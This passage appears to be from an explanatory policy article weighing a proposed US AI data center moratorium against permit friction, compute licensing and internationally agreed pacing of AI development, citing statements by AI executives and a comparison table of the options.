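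Others think the alliance would do more harm than good. The LessWrong post favors a treaty banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), with inspectors monitoring data centers to verify compliance. It warns that a moratorium led by Sanders could make AI safety look like a left-wing environmental cause and turn Republicans against later rules. Masley objects to winning support with exaggerated claims about water use, and fears that voters will treat a data center ban as a substitute for regulating AI models. Hawley's support slightly weakens the worry about partisanship. Masley's concern about substitution is harder to dismiss, because a politician can get credit for a local ban that hardly affects the leading developers.

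The labor journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's warnings about human extinction alienated some people on the labor left.

### Developers who want a slower pace and faster permits

The bill supports its case for a pause with statements by AI executives, most of them conditional. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, lists the recent ones. Elon Musk said in December 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. In August, according to Axios, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had temporarily paused some training.

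Some of the same companies have lobbied to build faster. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed economic zones with quicker permits for the solar farms, wind farms and reactors that would power AI. That July, Anthropic estimated in *Build AI in America* that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts of power by 2028, and asked the government to lease federal land and speed up environmental reviews.

These positions can be consistent. A company may believe that AI is dangerous and still prefer that the most capable systems run in the United States, where it can influence the rules. A country with plenty of computing power may also be more willing to slow down, because it could lose some of its lead and still be ahead. But faster permits would help the companies immediately, while the slowdown depends on an agreement among rivals, which no company can secure alone. The bill doesn't meet the executives'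 condition, since a chip export ban would not make China stop.

### Licensing and agreed pacing

Governments could instead limit dangerous AI directly. A licensing rule would require developers to get permission before starting a training run that uses more than a set number of calculations. Companies or countries could also agree to limit how quickly they train more capable models and let others check that they comply.

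| | Targeting | Durability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal friction | Poor, because it depends on the site and not the model | Spread across many laws and local bodies, but governments can waive much of it | Slow and uneven, one project or law at a time |
| National moratorium | Covers most new AI capacity, along with some ordinary cloud computing | Needs lasting support in Congress | One act of Congress could end it, with a risk of a sudden jump |
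| Licensing | Aimed at the largest training runs | Stronger in a statute than in an executive order; the threshold needs updating | A regulator can change the threshold or approve a single run |
| Agreed pacing | Aimed at the most capable models | Lasts while the parties trust each other's compliance | Quick to relax, but also quick to collapse |

Legal friction's main advantage is its durability. NEPA has survived for more than half a century, though in a weaker form. President Biden's 2023 order that developers report training runs above $10^{26}$ calculations lasted about 15 months before President Trump revoked it. A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as software improves. If software efficiency triples each year, after two years a run of $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ calculations could match one at the original threshold and escape the rule. Competitors who agree to pace development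 may break antitrust law by jointly restricting their output, unless the government protects them.

Governments can address AI risks much faster directly than through permits. Masley mentions that the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models, Fable and Mythos, over their cybersecurity capabilities. A zoning board can't target a particular model. Asterisk recommends a federal AI safety institute that could require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing, and legal protection for employees who report dangers.

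Large data centers would make either licensing or agreed pacing easier to enforce, because inspectors can find them and measure their power use. Governments can use that advantage without delaying construction. The moratorium bill, for example, would let the Energy Department inspect AI data centers and demand records from their owners, and Congress could grant those powers without the moratorium.

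The best remaining argument for legal friction is that it already exists, while licensing and agreed pacing would take time to set up. This matters most to people who expect dangerous AI within a few years, when even a poorly aimed delay might help. But a delay of hours or months gives governments little time to set up anything better. Legal friction could cause longer delays in a later industrial explosion, since a two-year wait for each generation of machines would lengthen a one-year doubling time to two years. Even then, it would help only if other countries slowed down too.
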